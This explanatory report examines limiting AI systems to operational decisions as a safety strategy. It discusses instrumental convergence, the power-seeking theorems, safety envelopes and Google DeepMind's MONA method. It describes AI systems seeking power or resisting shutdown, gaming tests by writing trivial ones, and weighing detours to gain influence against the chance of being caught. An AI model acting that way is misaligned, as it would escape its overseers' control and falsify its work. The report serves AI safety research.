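# Limiting AI to operational decisions as a safety strategy, and where it fails

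## What the proposal is, and what counts as an operational, strategic or meta-level decision

Limiting AI to operational decisions is a proposed strategy for keeping advanced AI safe. An AI system carries out well-defined work, such as writing a piece of software or keeping a server running, while people set the goals, make the long-range plans, decide which code to accept, and decide how to build and train the AI system itself. The strategy has no settled name. Computer scientists, governance researchers, software engineers and a US senator have each proposed a version, and they differ about which decisions people should keep and why.

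The proposal responds to a common worry among AI safety researchers that a capable AI system could come to pursue aims its makers never intended, and that people might then find it hard to stop. Much work on that problem tries to give AI systems the right aims, whereas this proposal limits which decisions they make. A *task restriction* is a rule that confines an AI system to operational decisions and reserves the others for people. It usually comes with *approval steps*, points at which work stops until a person accepts or rejects what the AI system proposes. The rule depends on which decisions count as operational, and management theorists had an answer to that question sixty years ago.

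### From Anthony's three processes to a hierarchy of goals

*Framework for Analysis* (Anthony, 1964) splits the planning and control of a company into three processes. Strategic planning is deciding on changes to the company's objectives, the resources for reaching them and the policies that govern those resources. Examples include deciding which markets to serve, whether to sell a division and what dividend to pay. Management control is the effort to ensure that managers obtain and use resources well within those strategic choices, mainly through the yearly budget. Technical control covers activities for which someone can work out, at least roughly, the best relation between inputs and outputs.

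Anthony's example of technical control is stock-keeping. If a firm knows the demand for an item, the cost of making and storing it, the time it takes to produce and the loss from an unfilled order, it can calculate how much to stock, and reasonable people will accept the answer. He contrasts this with the firm's legal department. The firm cannot measure the quality of legal advice, or even the quantity, so two managers who disagree about how much of it to buy have no objective way to settle the matter. Strategy is harder still to judge, and in a chart comparing strategic planning with management control, Anthony rates the soundness of a strategic plan "extremely difficult" to appraise.

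He also thought that a programmer could in principle write the rules of technical control into a computer and leave the exceptions to human judgment. Whether a clerk or a computer then applied the rules was, in his view, mostly a question of cost. He thought it was a mistake to conclude that computers would make middle managers obsolete, but he saw the boundary of technical control moving. Factories had begun to use linear programming, a mathematical method for finding the best use of limited resources, to set production schedules that foremen used to set by intuition. Firms were also starting to plan salesmen's calls with models, and he expected the shift to continue. He wrote that the processes shade into one another, so the boundary is not sharp.

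In his 1965 book, Anthony renamed the lowest process "operational control". Gorry and Morton (1971), in *A Framework for Management Information Systems*, combined his scheme with the economist Herbert Simon's distinction between routine problems, which have a definite procedure, and novel ones, which require judgment. They called these structured and unstructured problems, and held that computers could take over much or all of the work on the structured kind. Writers on AI tend to treat "low-level" and "routine enough to check" as a single property, which is convenient but not quite safe. Anthony's levels sort decisions by purpose and Simon's distinction sorts them by how people solve them, so a problem can be both operational and unstructured, as when a server fails in a way nobody has seen before.

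*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) applies this tradition to AI. It defines control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. By that definition, a company can lose control if AI disrupts its ability to choose its own goals, even if no machine seizes control. Systems far short of superhuman ability can cause that disruption. The paper arranges goals in a hierarchy. Strategic goals and decisions are abstract, long-term and difficult to prove wrong at the outset. Tactical ones are better defined and support the strategy. Operational ones put the tactics into effect, mostly by set procedure, and mistakes in them usually come to light. The paper places what it calls ideals above all three levels. These are an organization's mission, its very long-term vision, or the ends it values for their own sake. People derive strategic goals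 from ideals, often without having consciously chosen those ideals.

In this report, an *operational decision* is a low-level choice about how to carry out a given task. Someone can check its result during the work or soon after. A *tactical decision* is a middle-level choice that turns a strategy into tasks. A *strategic decision* is a high-level, long-range choice that guides many later choices and is hard to check when it is made.

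AI requires a further category of decision. In Anthony's scheme, a stock-keeping formula triggering an order is technical control, but devising the formula is management control. With an AI system, the equivalent of devising the formula is choosing what the system learns to do, what it may access or change, and how anyone will test it. Such a choice is a *meta-level decision*, which is a decision about an AI system itself or about what directs it, meaning its objectives, training, tests, permissions or approved code. The size of a change is a poor guide to its level, because one changed line in a permissions file may matter more than three months of new features.

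*Artificial Intelligence Software Structured to Simulate Human Working Memory, Mental Imagery* (2022) recommends letting AI draft code at scale but requiring a person to supply the intent behind meta-level changes. These include changes to the system's tool permissions, what it remembers, what it logs, the rewards that shape its learning, the definitions of its evaluations, and the checks that code must pass before it goes live. The human reviewer would have to explain why each change should be made, what risks it brings, and how the company will monitor it.

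### Ten decisions at a software company

A hypothetical company of forty people sells appointment-booking software to medical clinics. Its AI system writes code, runs the servers and drafts plans. Ten of the decisions the company faces in an ordinary year are classified below as operational, strategic or meta-level.

| Decision | Level | When someone can tell whether it was right |
|---|---|---|
| Correct a bug that shifts appointments by an hour when the clocks change | Operational | At once, by running a test |
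| Add two servers on Monday morning, when the clinics log in | Operational | Within minutes, from response times |
| Rewrite a slow database query | Operational | The same day, by comparing speed and results |
| Break the text-message reminder project into tasks and put them in order | Tactical | Over some weeks, as tasks finish or stall |
| Choose which clinics move to the new version first | Tactical | Over some weeks, from complaints and support calls |
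| Stop selling to small clinics and pursue hospitals | Strategic | After years, and even then nobody sees how the other choice would have gone |
| Build a payment service instead of renting one | Strategic | After a year or more |
| Accept the AI system's finished bug fix into the product's code | Meta-level | Partly at once; a hidden fault may take months to surface |
| Let the AI system delete customer records without asking | Meta-level | Possibly only after something has gone wrong |
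| Change the score that trains the AI system from "bugs fixed" to "support tickets closed" | Meta-level | After retraining, if anyone looks for side effects |

Under a strict task restriction, the AI system makes only the three operational decisions. It may draft material for any of the other seven, but people make those decisions.

Two rows in the table concern the same few lines of code. Writing the fix for the clock bug is operational, since a test shows whether the appointments now come out right. Accepting the fix is a meta-level decision, because approved code helps direct the AI system from then on. The system reads that code, builds on it and uses it to run the servers. The change in the last row, though it looks like bookkeeping, gives the AI system a new incentive in every later operational decision, because a system scored on closing tickets can raise its score by closing them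 unsolved.

### The main versions of the proposal

Chin and colleagues come closest to stating the restriction plainly in a recommendation for companies, governments and other organized groups. AI may set lower-level goals, provided the group properly checks them before acting on them. For higher-level goals, AI may have to be limited to supplying analysis without directly suggesting what the goals might be, while the group sets them through its usual bodies, such as a management board. At the booking company, the AI system could report how many hospitals lack booking software and what hospitals pay for it, but it would not suggest pursuing hospitals. Chin and colleagues say only that groups "might" wish to work this way. They name operational goals as the safe case and strategic goals as the risky one, but don't say whether AI may set tactical goals. Under the strict definition of a task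 restriction, humans set those too.

In *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* (2022), the computer scientists Barak and Edelman draw a similar line between occupations. Software developers, architects and engineers deliver products that others can judge on their merits, while leaders of companies and countries choose strategies that nobody can assess with confidence until they have been carried out. Barak and Edelman imagine a firm with a human chief executive and AI engineers and advisers competing against a firm run entirely by AI, and they doubt that the all-AI firm would have a decisive edge.

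Barak and Edelman also separate two ways of using AI to run a company. An "AI Advisor" simulates the effects of a decision and perhaps recommends one, with an explanation people can follow, such as "sell this product at a loss, because that will raise our market share." People still decide. An "AI CEO" picks a long-run strategy that has no short explanation and pays off only if the firm sticks with it, much as a chess program may sacrifice its queen for reasons spread across thousands of possible continuations. The firm's owners would have to follow the strategy blindly. The AI Advisor has more latitude than the adviser Chin and colleagues describe, since it may propose a course of action. Chin and colleagues recommend a policy, while Barak and Edelman mostly forecast that AI's main advantage will be in short-term work, because long-range planning has diminishing returns. If that forecast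 is wrong, their essay gives companies much less reason to limit AI to such work.

Manheim (2018), in *Oversight of Unsafe Systems via Dynamic Safety Envelopes*, starts from a practical difficulty with approval steps. Machine-learning systems earn their keep by being fast and cheap, and a person who must approve each action takes that advantage away. His alternative is to have people set the bounds and let the system act freely inside them. He describes three kinds of bound:

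- A provable safety envelope, for settings whose dynamics people fully understand. A self-driving car may follow any driving policy so long as it keeps far enough back to stop even if the car ahead brakes as hard as is physically possible. If every car obeys rules of this kind, one can prove that they never collide.
- A circuit breaker of the sort that stock exchanges use, which halts trading when a price moves too far. It needs no model of the market and gives a much weaker assurance.
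- A dynamic safety envelope, which people revise as conditions change, at the pace people need, with automated monitors to tell them when to look.

Manheim illustrates the dynamic envelope with a system that bans propaganda accounts automatically. An opponent could feed it messages designed to make it ban the wrong people. If a monitor detects an abrupt change in the pattern of messages, it can make the system pause, or leave the suspect data out of its training, until someone has reviewed the messages. The envelope can also list kinds of account that the system may never suspend on its own. At the booking company, the equivalent might be a limit of twenty servers and a fixed hourly budget, with a halt whenever traffic stops looking like clinics making appointments. Manheim had narrow systems in mind, knew of no working example of a dynamic envelope, and called the idea a stop-gap. His version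 adds the idea that people can keep control by setting limits instead of deciding cases, and setting those limits is a meta-level decision in the terms used here.

In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) wants companies to build "Tool AI", which is restricted in what it is as well as in what it is used for. He describes the dangerous kind of AI as combining high autonomy, broad generality and high intelligence. He wants governments to prevent systems that have all three at or above the level of the best humans, partly by capping the computation used to train and run them. Systems that don't combine all three at that level can still be very capable. The ninth chapter, *Engineering the future*, sets two conditions for meaningful human control. People must be centrally involved in what the system does and must not delegate key decisions to it, and any remaining autonomy must come with a guarantee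 about its scope, stated as a probability of failure with a reason to believe that figure. The best reason would be a mathematical proof, for instance that a person can always shut the program down. Aguirre says such proofs are feasible now for short programs and simple properties, and hopes AI will help extend them. His second condition is therefore well out of reach for the large AI systems that companies use.

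Statements that reserve both planning and code approval for people are rare. The closest match is *What Should I Do?* (2026), which offers guidelines for using AI on a software development team. The guidelines limit AI's role in setting strategic vision and in work that depends on human relationships. Under them, teams should also have AI make changes in increments small enough for a person to review, and hold consequential changes until a person signs off. AI may inform task plans, schedules and the assignment of work if it discloses its assumptions, which is a reasonable treatment of the tactical level that Chin and colleagues leave open. The guidelines are meant to help teams produce good software and don't depend on a theory of dangerous AI, but they divide work between AI and people in nearly the same way as the safety proposal.

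Other proposals reserve decisions for humans based on their consequences, with little attention to their level. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) recommends separating the ability to analyze and advise from the authority to execute, so that a highly capable system need not be highly autonomous. It also suggests requiring human or institutional authorization for consequential decisions. In *Keeping Humans in the Loop*, John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, proposes that the person approving a consequential action must also understand the rationale for it. The *AI Guardrails Act 1 Pager* (2026), from Senator Slotkin's office, describes a bill that would prohibit three uses of AI by the US Department of Defense, including launching or detonating nuclear weapons. The rationale given is that some command decisions are too risky and consequential for machines, whatever the merits of AI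 in making them.

### Motive, checking and damage

People who favor some form of the restriction give three different reasons for it, and they often give more than one at once.

One reason for the restriction is that it removes a motive for seeking power. An *instrumental goal*, such as acquiring resources or continuing to operate, is sought because it helps with almost any other goal. An AI system that plans years ahead has uses for money, computing power and freedom from interference, while a system that only has to fix the current bug seems to have fewer. The difference is in their *horizon*, which is how far ahead a system's training or planning takes results into account. Holden Karnofsky gives this reason in Cold Takes' *High-level hopes for AI alignment*, where he describes "limited AI" that might be short-sighted, narrow in its abilities or easily satisfied. He grants that a short-sighted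 system might still try to gain power over the next few hours, but it would have no cause to behave well today in the hope of more power later. Barak and Edelman go further and claim, based on their account of training, that systems with only short-term goals cannot by design have a long-term goal such as taking over the world.

Karnofsky's own example shows that this reason is more about how an AI is trained than what job it does. He compares an AI system that learns to write the code a particular human would write with one that learns to write whatever code best achieves some goal. Both would do the same job at the booking company, but he thinks only the goal-driven one is likely to develop dangerous ambitions. He also guesses that it would get more done in a competitive world.

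Chin and colleagues base their recommendation on how easily people can check each kind of goal. People can examine an operational goal before, during or immediately after the work, whereas a strategic goal may stay unproven long after everyone has acted on it. They add that organizations seldom set strategic goals, so there is little data from which an AI system could learn to set them well. They worry that as a company adopts one AI-generated plan after another, its stated objectives will slowly drift away from what its members value, without any single decision being clearly wrong. They base this worry on the way consulting firms now sell AI strategy tools, not on a measured case of drift. Barak and Edelman also rely on checking, since they define their AI engineer by work that can stand on its own merits, and *What Should I Do?* does the same when it calls for changes that a person can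 review.

The remaining reason is to limit damage. Manheim's envelopes and the second of Aguirre's conditions are meant to bound what a system can do, whether it makes a mistake, is compromised by an attacker or pursues its own aims. The Slotkin bill has the same logic. People can cap an AI system's spending without knowing its aims. But this protection covers only what the system does directly. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* points out that people and other software can act on a system's advice even when the system has no access to anything, and that a malicious user can exploit a system that has very little autonomy.

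These reasons would restrict different decisions. Suppose the booking company's AI system is about to delete ten thousand old customer records to free up storage. A rule based on quick checking might allow this, because the task is low-level and anyone can see within seconds whether the records are gone. A rule based on damage would stop it, because the company cannot undo the deletion without a backup. A limit on direct damage would not cover a memo recommending hospitals over small clinics, since the memo changes nothing by itself, but a rule based on quick checking would keep AI from settling that question. Someone concerned about motive would worry about an AI system whose training rewarded it for the company's profits five years out, even if it only ever fixed bugs.

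The reasons for reserving decisions for people all apply to meta-level decisions. A new training score can give an AI system a new motive, a weaker test can hide its mistakes, and a wider permission can increase the damage it can do. AI companies have not yet said in detail which of these decisions they will reserve for people. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) reports that Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, is considering "human review and approval of certain decisions" as AI agents take on more of its research, but has not specified which ones. Existing taxonomies of AI research cover some of these decisions without establishing which are critical for safety. The paper therefore proposes that companies disclose which decisions they reserve for people, how they ensure that the people approving them can judge independently, and every case in which an AI agent made a reserved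 decision anyway.

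## Why a narrow task might give an AI system no reason to seek power

The most ambitious argument for restricting an AI system to narrow tasks is that the system would then have no motive to seek power. Reviewers can miss a fault, and a capable system might get around a spending cap, but a system with no use for power would have no reason to work against either safeguard. Whether narrow work removes the motive depends on where the motive comes from.

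### Goals that serve almost any other goal

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro in 2008 and the philosopher Nick Bostrom in 2012 argued that AI systems with very different final goals would tend to share some instrumental goals, which are useful for achieving other goals. Researchers call this claim instrumental convergence. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, lists five such goals that Bostrom later set out, following Omohundro: staying in operation, keeping one's goals unchanged, improving one's own abilities, developing technology and acquiring resources. The claim doesn't assume a survival instinct. A system built to cure a disease and one built to win chess tournaments would both do better with more computing power, and both would fail if switched off too early. The argument applies mainly to long-range goals, since power takes time to become useful.

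Even a task as narrow as hide and seek can give an AI system a reason to control resources. Carlsmith describes an experiment in which OpenAI trained two teams of simulated agents to play the game among movable blocks and ramps. The hiders earned reward only for staying out of sight, and the seekers only for seeing them. The hiders still learned to barricade themselves with the blocks and to lock the ramps away before the seekers could use them. Carlsmith is unsure how much planning this involved, and the trainers were not trying to discourage this behavior.

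Carlsmith thinks the serious danger comes from systems that combine three properties. *Advanced capability* means outperforming the best humans at some task that brings power today, such as scientific research, hacking, persuasion or business strategy. *Agentic planning* means making and carrying out plans toward objectives, using a model of the world. *Strategic awareness* means that this model is good enough to predict the effects of gaining or losing power over people, including the effects of someone trying to turn the system off. AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, makes plans but lacks strategic awareness because it models only the game. In 2021, Carlsmith put the chance of an existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 at about 5%, and raised it to more than 10% a year later.

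A task restriction doesn't directly remove any of the three properties. Even if the booking company's AI system is only supposed to fix bugs, it might be excellent at hacking, plan a repair in twenty steps and know what access an administrator's password gives. Carlsmith's definition of planning includes systems that plan only when given a task and systems without long-term objectives.

The restriction might change whether gaining power would help the system achieve its objective. Carlsmith gives the example of an AI system that runs an electrical grid and, during certain storms, sends electricity to only one of the two towns it should supply. This fault is harmful, but the system isn't breaking into other computers to improve its calculations or stopping engineers from disconnecting it. People can find the fault and correct it. Supporters of the motive argument hope that AI systems with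 narrow tasks will fail only in this way.

### What the power-seeking theorems prove

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) formalizes part of the argument using Markov decision processes, a standard model in which an agent moves among a finite number of states, each with its own reward. A policy is a rule for what the agent does in every state, and an optimal policy is one that no other policy can beat. Later rewards are weighted by the discount rate γ, a number between 0 and 1, so that a reward *t* steps away counts for γ^t of its value. A reward ten steps away counts for about a thousandth of its value at γ = 0.5 and about nine tenths at γ = 0.99.

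They define power as the ability to achieve many different goals. To measure it in a state *s*, they average over a range of possible reward functions:

Power(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × average of [V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

Here V* is the total discounted reward an optimal policy earns starting from *s*, and R(s) is the reward for already being in *s*, which the agent did nothing to bring about. The fraction in front keeps the result finite as γ approaches 1.

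In one example, the agent starts at a point with three exits. One leads to a shutdown state that the agent can never leave. Another leads to a left-hand room with one place where the agent can stay and one it can only pass through. The third leads to a right-hand room with two places to stay. If every reward is a random number between 0 and 1, shutdown has a power of 1/2, the average of one draw. A place to stay in the right-hand room has a power of 2/3, the average of the higher of two draws.

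The proof swaps the rewards of matching places in the two rooms. If a set of rewards makes the left-hand room the better choice, the swap makes the right-hand room the better choice. Each set of rewards that favors left therefore has a partner that favors right, while some sets that favor right have no partner. Turner and colleagues conclude that going right is optimal for "most" reward functions. By "most" they mean only that at least as many rearrangements of the rewards favor right as favor left, which is much weaker than "nearly all".

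Some of these theorems hold at every discount rate, but they require one set of options to contain an exact copy of another, a condition the paper calls hard to satisfy. The broader results, including the one on avoiding shutdown, assume a discount rate of γ = 1. With that discount rate, an agent maximizes its average reward over an endless future and ignores any reward it receives only briefly.

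The example with three exits shows how much the discount rate matters. If all rewards are again random, an agent with γ = 0 looks only at the next state, so shutdown is its best choice a third of the time. For an agent with γ = 1, shutdown has to beat every long-run alternative in both rooms, and it is best slightly less than a quarter of the time. The gap widens in larger environments such as the video game Pac-Man, where a player who is eaten reaches a single final screen, but a player who stays alive can still reach thousands of long-run outcomes.

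An agent that cares only about the next step gains nothing from keeping its options open, which gives some support to the argument that a narrow task may give an AI system no motive to seek power. Turner and colleagues conjecture that agents with discount rates close to 1 would accumulate resources at others' expense.

The theorems are much weaker evidence about the AI systems people train. Turner and colleagues point out that agents usually see only part of their environment and that learned policies are rarely optimal. They state that they have not proved that superintelligent AI would seek power. They also construct a small environment in which the move that gains more power is optimal for only a third of random reward functions. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) relaxes the optimality assumption with a theorem that extends the power-seeking result to near-optimal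 policies.

A larger gap is that the theorems define the agent as maximizing a reward function, while in training, reward is a signal used to adjust a neural network, which may end up pursuing something else. Counting possible reward functions doesn't show what the network will pursue either. Nearly all the mathematical functions that fit a few hundred addition problems give wrong answers to new ones, yet neural networks trained on such problems can learn to add.

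Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence*, review the argument that AI systems will seek power as one of two influential arguments that AI could cause a catastrophe. The philosopher David Thorstad objects to an earlier step in this argument. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), he writes that its defenders move too quickly from saying that power would be useful to an agent to saying that the agent will pursue it. Money would serve many of his own goals, he writes, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. Predicting a catastrophe also requires showing that AI systems would pursue power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity.

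Thorstad also devised a counterexample called Dreamland. It replaces the shutdown state with a large network of harmless states where the agent counts sheep and can never leave. Because Dreamland has so many states, the theorem now implies that most reward functions favor entering it. If that is a good prediction, providing a Dreamland is an easy way to keep AI systems harmless. If a sophisticated agent would instead treat Dreamland as hardly different from being switched off, the number of states is a poor guide to its behavior. Thorstad leans toward the second answer, which is more convincing.

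His objections don't help the case for a task restriction, however. If counting states can't show that far-sighted systems will seek power, it also can't show that short-sighted systems are safe. A simpler point about benefits and drawbacks supports the motive argument better.

### When a detour pays

The following calculation is an illustration with invented numbers. The booking company's AI system earns 1 point for each step of ordinary work. It could instead spend *k* steps gaining influence, such as wider permissions and control of more servers. It would earn nothing during those steps and 1 + *g* points for each step afterwards. Over a horizon of *H* steps, ordinary work earns *H* points and the detour earns (H − k)(1 + g). The detour pays only if

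H > k(1 + g)/g

If the system has no fixed end point and instead discounts later rewards, the detour increases its total discounted reward when γ^k × (1 + g) is greater than 1.

| Steps needed to gain influence (*k*) | Extra points per step afterwards (*g*) | Detour pays if the horizon is longer than | Or, with discounting, if γ is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 110 steps | 0.99 |
| 10 | 1 | 20 steps | 0.93 |
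| 10 | 9 | about 11 steps | 0.79 |
| 2 | 1 | 4 steps | 0.71 |

Suppose the company manages to limit the system's horizon to 15 steps. If gaining influence takes ten steps and then doubles the system's earnings, seeking influence first earns 10 points and ordinary work earns 15, so the system has no reason to seek influence. The next version of the system is better at navigating a network and needs only two steps to gain influence. Seeking influence first now earns 26 points, and the same limit no longer protects the company. Carlsmith likewise notes that which timespans are short enough to be safe depends on how much a system can do in them.

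If a system needs time *k* to gain influence and its planning horizon is no longer than *k*, it does not benefit from seeking influence, however much that influence would later help it. To rely on this, a company would have to know how quickly its system could gain influence, which may change with each new model or permission.

The chance of being caught also matters. Suppose there is an even chance that someone notices the system's detour to gain influence and shuts it down before it earns anything. If influence would only double its earnings, the detour doesn't raise its expected earnings, however long its horizon. Monitoring and approval steps can therefore weaken a motive that remains after the horizon is limited. But a skilled enough system can get around this protection too. Carlsmith compares the situation to hiring a contractor, Bob, who wants money for himself. Paying Bob for his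 work and keeping him out of the company's bank account is normally enough, but it might not be if he were a better hacker or better at avoiding detection.

The calculation assumes that the system considers seizing power and compares totals. Carlsmith allows that training might instead produce systems that plan well but never consider seizing power. He doubts this would be easy, because such a system would understand how power could serve its objective and would have to keep leaving that fact out of its planning.

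### A narrow job and a narrow aim

In the calculation, *H* is the horizon of the system's *learned aim*, which is what its training has led it to pursue. The *assigned task*, which is what people ask the system to do, doesn't determine *H*. The motive argument works only if the learned aim is as limited as the assigned task, and there are several ways it might not be.

Even a perfect match between the two might not be enough, because a task can be narrow in subject and still have no natural end. Turner and colleagues recall a thought experiment by the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, in which a machine told to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous open problem in mathematics, turns the whole planet into computing equipment. The subject is narrow, but the machine could always use another computer. At the booking company, fixing the clock bug and keeping response times low both consist of operational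 decisions. The bug fix is finished when the test passes, but the work of keeping response times low never ends, and spare servers always help with it.

Training can also produce an aim that differs from the task. Carlsmith describes a system trained to reach the exit of a maze, where a green arrow marks the exit in every training example. The system may learn to look for green arrows instead, and nobody would notice until the arrow was somewhere else. Thorstad reports a real case in which researchers trained an agent to open chests with keys. The agent learned to collect keys for their own sake, and where there were plenty of keys, it gathered them and ignored the chests. Similarly, a system trained to fix bugs might learn to make tests pass, or to produce whatever reviewers accept.

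These learned aims are wrong, but they are no broader than the intended ones. A system that looks for green arrows has no more use for political influence than one that looks for exits. Thorstad is right that no such example comes close to showing an AI system that would disempower humanity to achieve its aims, and that many of the examples involve very simple systems.

Wider aims are more likely to come from the way companies build AI systems for narrow jobs. To make a bug-fixer, they usually adapt a general model, which has learned from text on almost every subject, or just give it instructions, rather than train a new one from scratch. Any aims the model picked up in general training come with it. Carlsmith adds that training on tasks with many sequential steps is likely to produce systems that look further ahead, which is one of the problems for developers trying to train short-sighted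 ones. A company might therefore give a strictly operational job to a model whose training rewarded it for finishing month-long projects.

Good performance is weak evidence about a system's aims. A system that understands its situation might do well in training because good results lead to deployment and more influence, whatever its ultimate goal. Carlsmith also raises the opposite possibility, that the systems that score best will be those that actually pursue what the trainers measure. He treats how often aims are mismatched as an open empirical question.

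Thorstad is more optimistic because language models understand human values well. He asked OpenAI's GPT-4o to imagine being a superintelligent computer whose only goal was to cure cancer as fast as possible, and asked whether it would give every living person tumors to speed up its research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This is weak evidence about motives because, as Carlsmith points out, a system can understand what people want without pursuing it. AI agents with access to real tools have also sometimes gone well beyond their assigned tasks.

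### Limiting ability as well as role

Proponents of *bounded AI* would close this gap by limiting what a system can do. A bounded system would be very good at one kind of work and too weak at everything else to gain power, whatever its goals. People would also keep the ability to interrupt it, in case they had misjudged its weaknesses. The limits would have to cover the whole system, including its tools, because a harmless model may become dangerous once someone connects it to a web browser and a payment account.

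A task restriction is supposed to keep the system's horizon, *H*, small, while a limit on ability keeps *k*, the number of steps needed to gain influence, large. Bounded AI is therefore a better safeguard than a task restriction when the system's aims are unknown. If the booking company's system could not write a persuasive email or break into a server, gaining influence might take it thousands of steps, so a mistake about its horizon would matter less.

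The approach suits some kinds of work well. AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind system that predicts the shapes of proteins, is extremely useful to biologists, though it can do little else. Carlsmith similarly argues that a system skilled at a particular kind of scientific research, but not at hacking, persuasion, investing or military strategy, might be just as useful for curing cancer as a more general one, and much less dangerous.

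Software is a harder case, and people propose task restrictions for it more often than for any other work. An AI system that repairs security holes has to recognize them, and the same skill lets it break into other systems. Without that skill, the system would lose much of its value to the company. Carlsmith warns that a specialized system can be very dangerous when its specialty is hacking, and that a group of specialized systems working closely together may behave like a single general one.

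Developers also have commercial reasons to build general systems. These systems adapt when the work changes, and some jobs have too little data to train a specialist system directly. Carlsmith's example is designing a good railway system, which a model may be able to learn only after broad training on other things. Supporters of bounded AI have pointed to odd gaps in the abilities of language models. One model from around early 2025, for example, could answer doctoral-level science questions but played tic-tac-toe badly. But nobody designed those gaps as safeguards, and developers have good reason to close them.

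Developers also have strong incentives to keep making their best systems more capable, so Carlsmith expects any safety method that relies on limited ability to become obsolete and need replacing. He suggests using limited systems to help find a method that works for stronger ones, but warns that they may not produce an adequate one.

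## Training AI systems to care only about the step in hand

Giving an AI system a short job doesn't make it short-sighted, so a company that wants a short-sighted system has to train for that. In 2022, Barak and Edelman argued that developers would often train systems this way anyway, because short-term objectives are easier to learn from. Researchers at Google DeepMind have since designed a training method specifically to make systems short-sighted and tested it on small tasks.

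### Why short objectives seemed the natural choice

In reinforcement learning, a system tries actions and training strengthens the ones that earn reward. Barak and Edelman start from a weakness of this method. Their claim 4 is that the learning signal may fade exponentially as the reward moves further away. Suppose each step of a task has a 5% chance of a mistake that ruins the attempt. The system will finish a ten-step task about 60% of the time, but a hundred-step task only about 0.6% of the time, so almost every long attempt ends with no reward to learn from. Programs that play chess or Go can cope because they have few legal moves and can return to an earlier position to try another, which a system dealing with real customers can't do.

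The obstacle is smaller when the system makes fewer mistakes. If the chance of a ruinous mistake falls to 0.5% per step, the system finishes the hundred-step task about 61% of the time. A developer who starts from a competent model can therefore train it on much longer tasks.

Claim 5 is that there will be powerful systems trained on short objectives. The standard example is a language model, which learns by predicting the next token (a word or part of a word) and gets a score for each prediction. It may later write long documents or act over many steps, but its training never looked that far ahead. Barak and Edelman expect training to fix most of a model's basic abilities, with little left to learn on the job. They estimate that a worker takes in about 2 million tokens a year. At that rate, a trillion tokens of training text would take half a million years to read. (Their essay says five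 million, a slip that doesn't affect the argument.)

In Claim 6, Barak and Edelman argue that short-range training will reliably produce a long-range goal only if that goal is linked to the training objective. They imagine an AI programmer that is rewarded in training when its code passes a set of tests. Once in use, it also writes the tests for its own future work. It could write one faulty test, accept a low score on the current task and get easy high scores from then on. They think this worry is unfounded because training rewarded the system for each task separately, never for the total.

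They point to similar behavior in GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020. If a text already contains ten repetitions of "blah", the next word is very likely to be "blah" too. A model that maximized its total score over a long text might accept a few bad predictions at the start and then keep repeating "blah". GPT-3 doesn't do this because its training scored each prediction separately, on text that people had written.

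Claim 6 is only that long-range goals need not emerge from short-range training, which leaves open that they sometimes will. Barak and Edelman also treat a trained system as a maximizer of its training objective, although training can instill a different aim, as with the maze-runner that follows green arrows. In a footnote, they concede that training on a series of short episodes could accidentally produce long-range goals "for subtle reasons". They think avoiding this would be easier than giving good goals to a system built to care about the distant future, but they don't explain how to avoid it.

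### How MONA scores an action

In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) present the Google DeepMind method, myopic optimization with non-myopic approval (MONA). They designed it to prevent reward hacking that needs at least two steps, none of which would be enough alone. Reward hacking means earning a high reward in a way the designers would not want if they understood it. Developers usually deal with it by noticing the bad behavior and changing the reward, but that fails if nobody notices.

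In ordinary reinforcement learning, the system learns to choose the action at step *i* that maximizes the expected value of

r_i + γr_(i+1) + γ²r_(i+2) + … + γ^(T−i)r_T

Here r_i is the reward at step *i*, T is the last step and γ is the discount rate. An early action gets credit for everything that follows from it. Under MONA, the system learns to choose the action that maximizes

I_i + A_i

where I_i is the immediate reward and A_i is an overseer's approval. The overseer may be a person or a program that stands in for one. Training proceeds as follows:

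1. The system takes one action.
2. The environment returns the immediate reward, if there is any.
3. The overseer estimates how much the action has improved the prospects for the rest of the task, without seeing what it actually leads to.
4. Training adds the two numbers and adjusts the system accordingly, so that it becomes more likely to repeat a high-scoring action in the same situation.
5. The system takes its next action, which training treats as a separate one-step task. Nothing that happens from here on changes the score of the earlier action.

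In process supervision, developers also reward individual steps, but unlike in MONA, they usually let later rewards count toward earlier actions. The system can then learn steps that look good to the overseer and also set up a hack.

A system trained with MONA can still carry out long plans. Suppose the booking company's AI system could reorganize a database before adding a feature. The reorganization earns no immediate reward, so a purely short-sighted system would skip it. But if an engineer can see why it will help, the engineer's approval gives the system a reason to do it. The foresight comes from the engineer, much as a task restriction leaves long-range judgment to people.

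Farquhar and colleagues prove that, at each step, a MONA agent can gain only by influencing the immediate result and the overseer's approval of the current action, whereas an ordinary agent can gain by influencing any later state or reward. The MONA agent therefore has no incentive to prepare a deception that would benefit it later, but it may still have an incentive to mislead the overseer now.

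### An AI programmer that writes its own tests

The main experiment closely resembles Barak and Edelman's example of an imagined programmer. An AI agent, the small Google language model Gemini 1.5 Flash, received a programming problem in ordinary language, wrote ten tests for it, and then wrote code to pass them. A fixed copy of the same model graded the tests. It checked whether each test was valid and correct, but not whether the tests together covered the problem. The code's score was the share of the agent's own tests that it passed, minus a small penalty for length.

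Farquhar and colleagues built a set of 1,149 problems, 649 for training and 500 for evaluation. They trained ten agents with ordinary reinforcement learning and ten with MONA, giving both groups the same rewards. The test-writing reward counted a tenth as much as the code reward. They measured real performance by running the finished code against separate, high-quality tests not used in training.

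As an invented example, suppose the agent can write either thorough tests or trivial ones, all of them correct, and its code will pass 60% of the thorough tests and all of the trivial ones. Ignoring the length penalty and discounting, ordinary reinforcement learning credits the test-writing step with 0.1 + 0.6 = 0.7 for thorough tests and 0.1 + 1 = 1.1 for trivial ones. MONA credits it with 0.1 either way, so the agent has no reason to prefer trivial tests.

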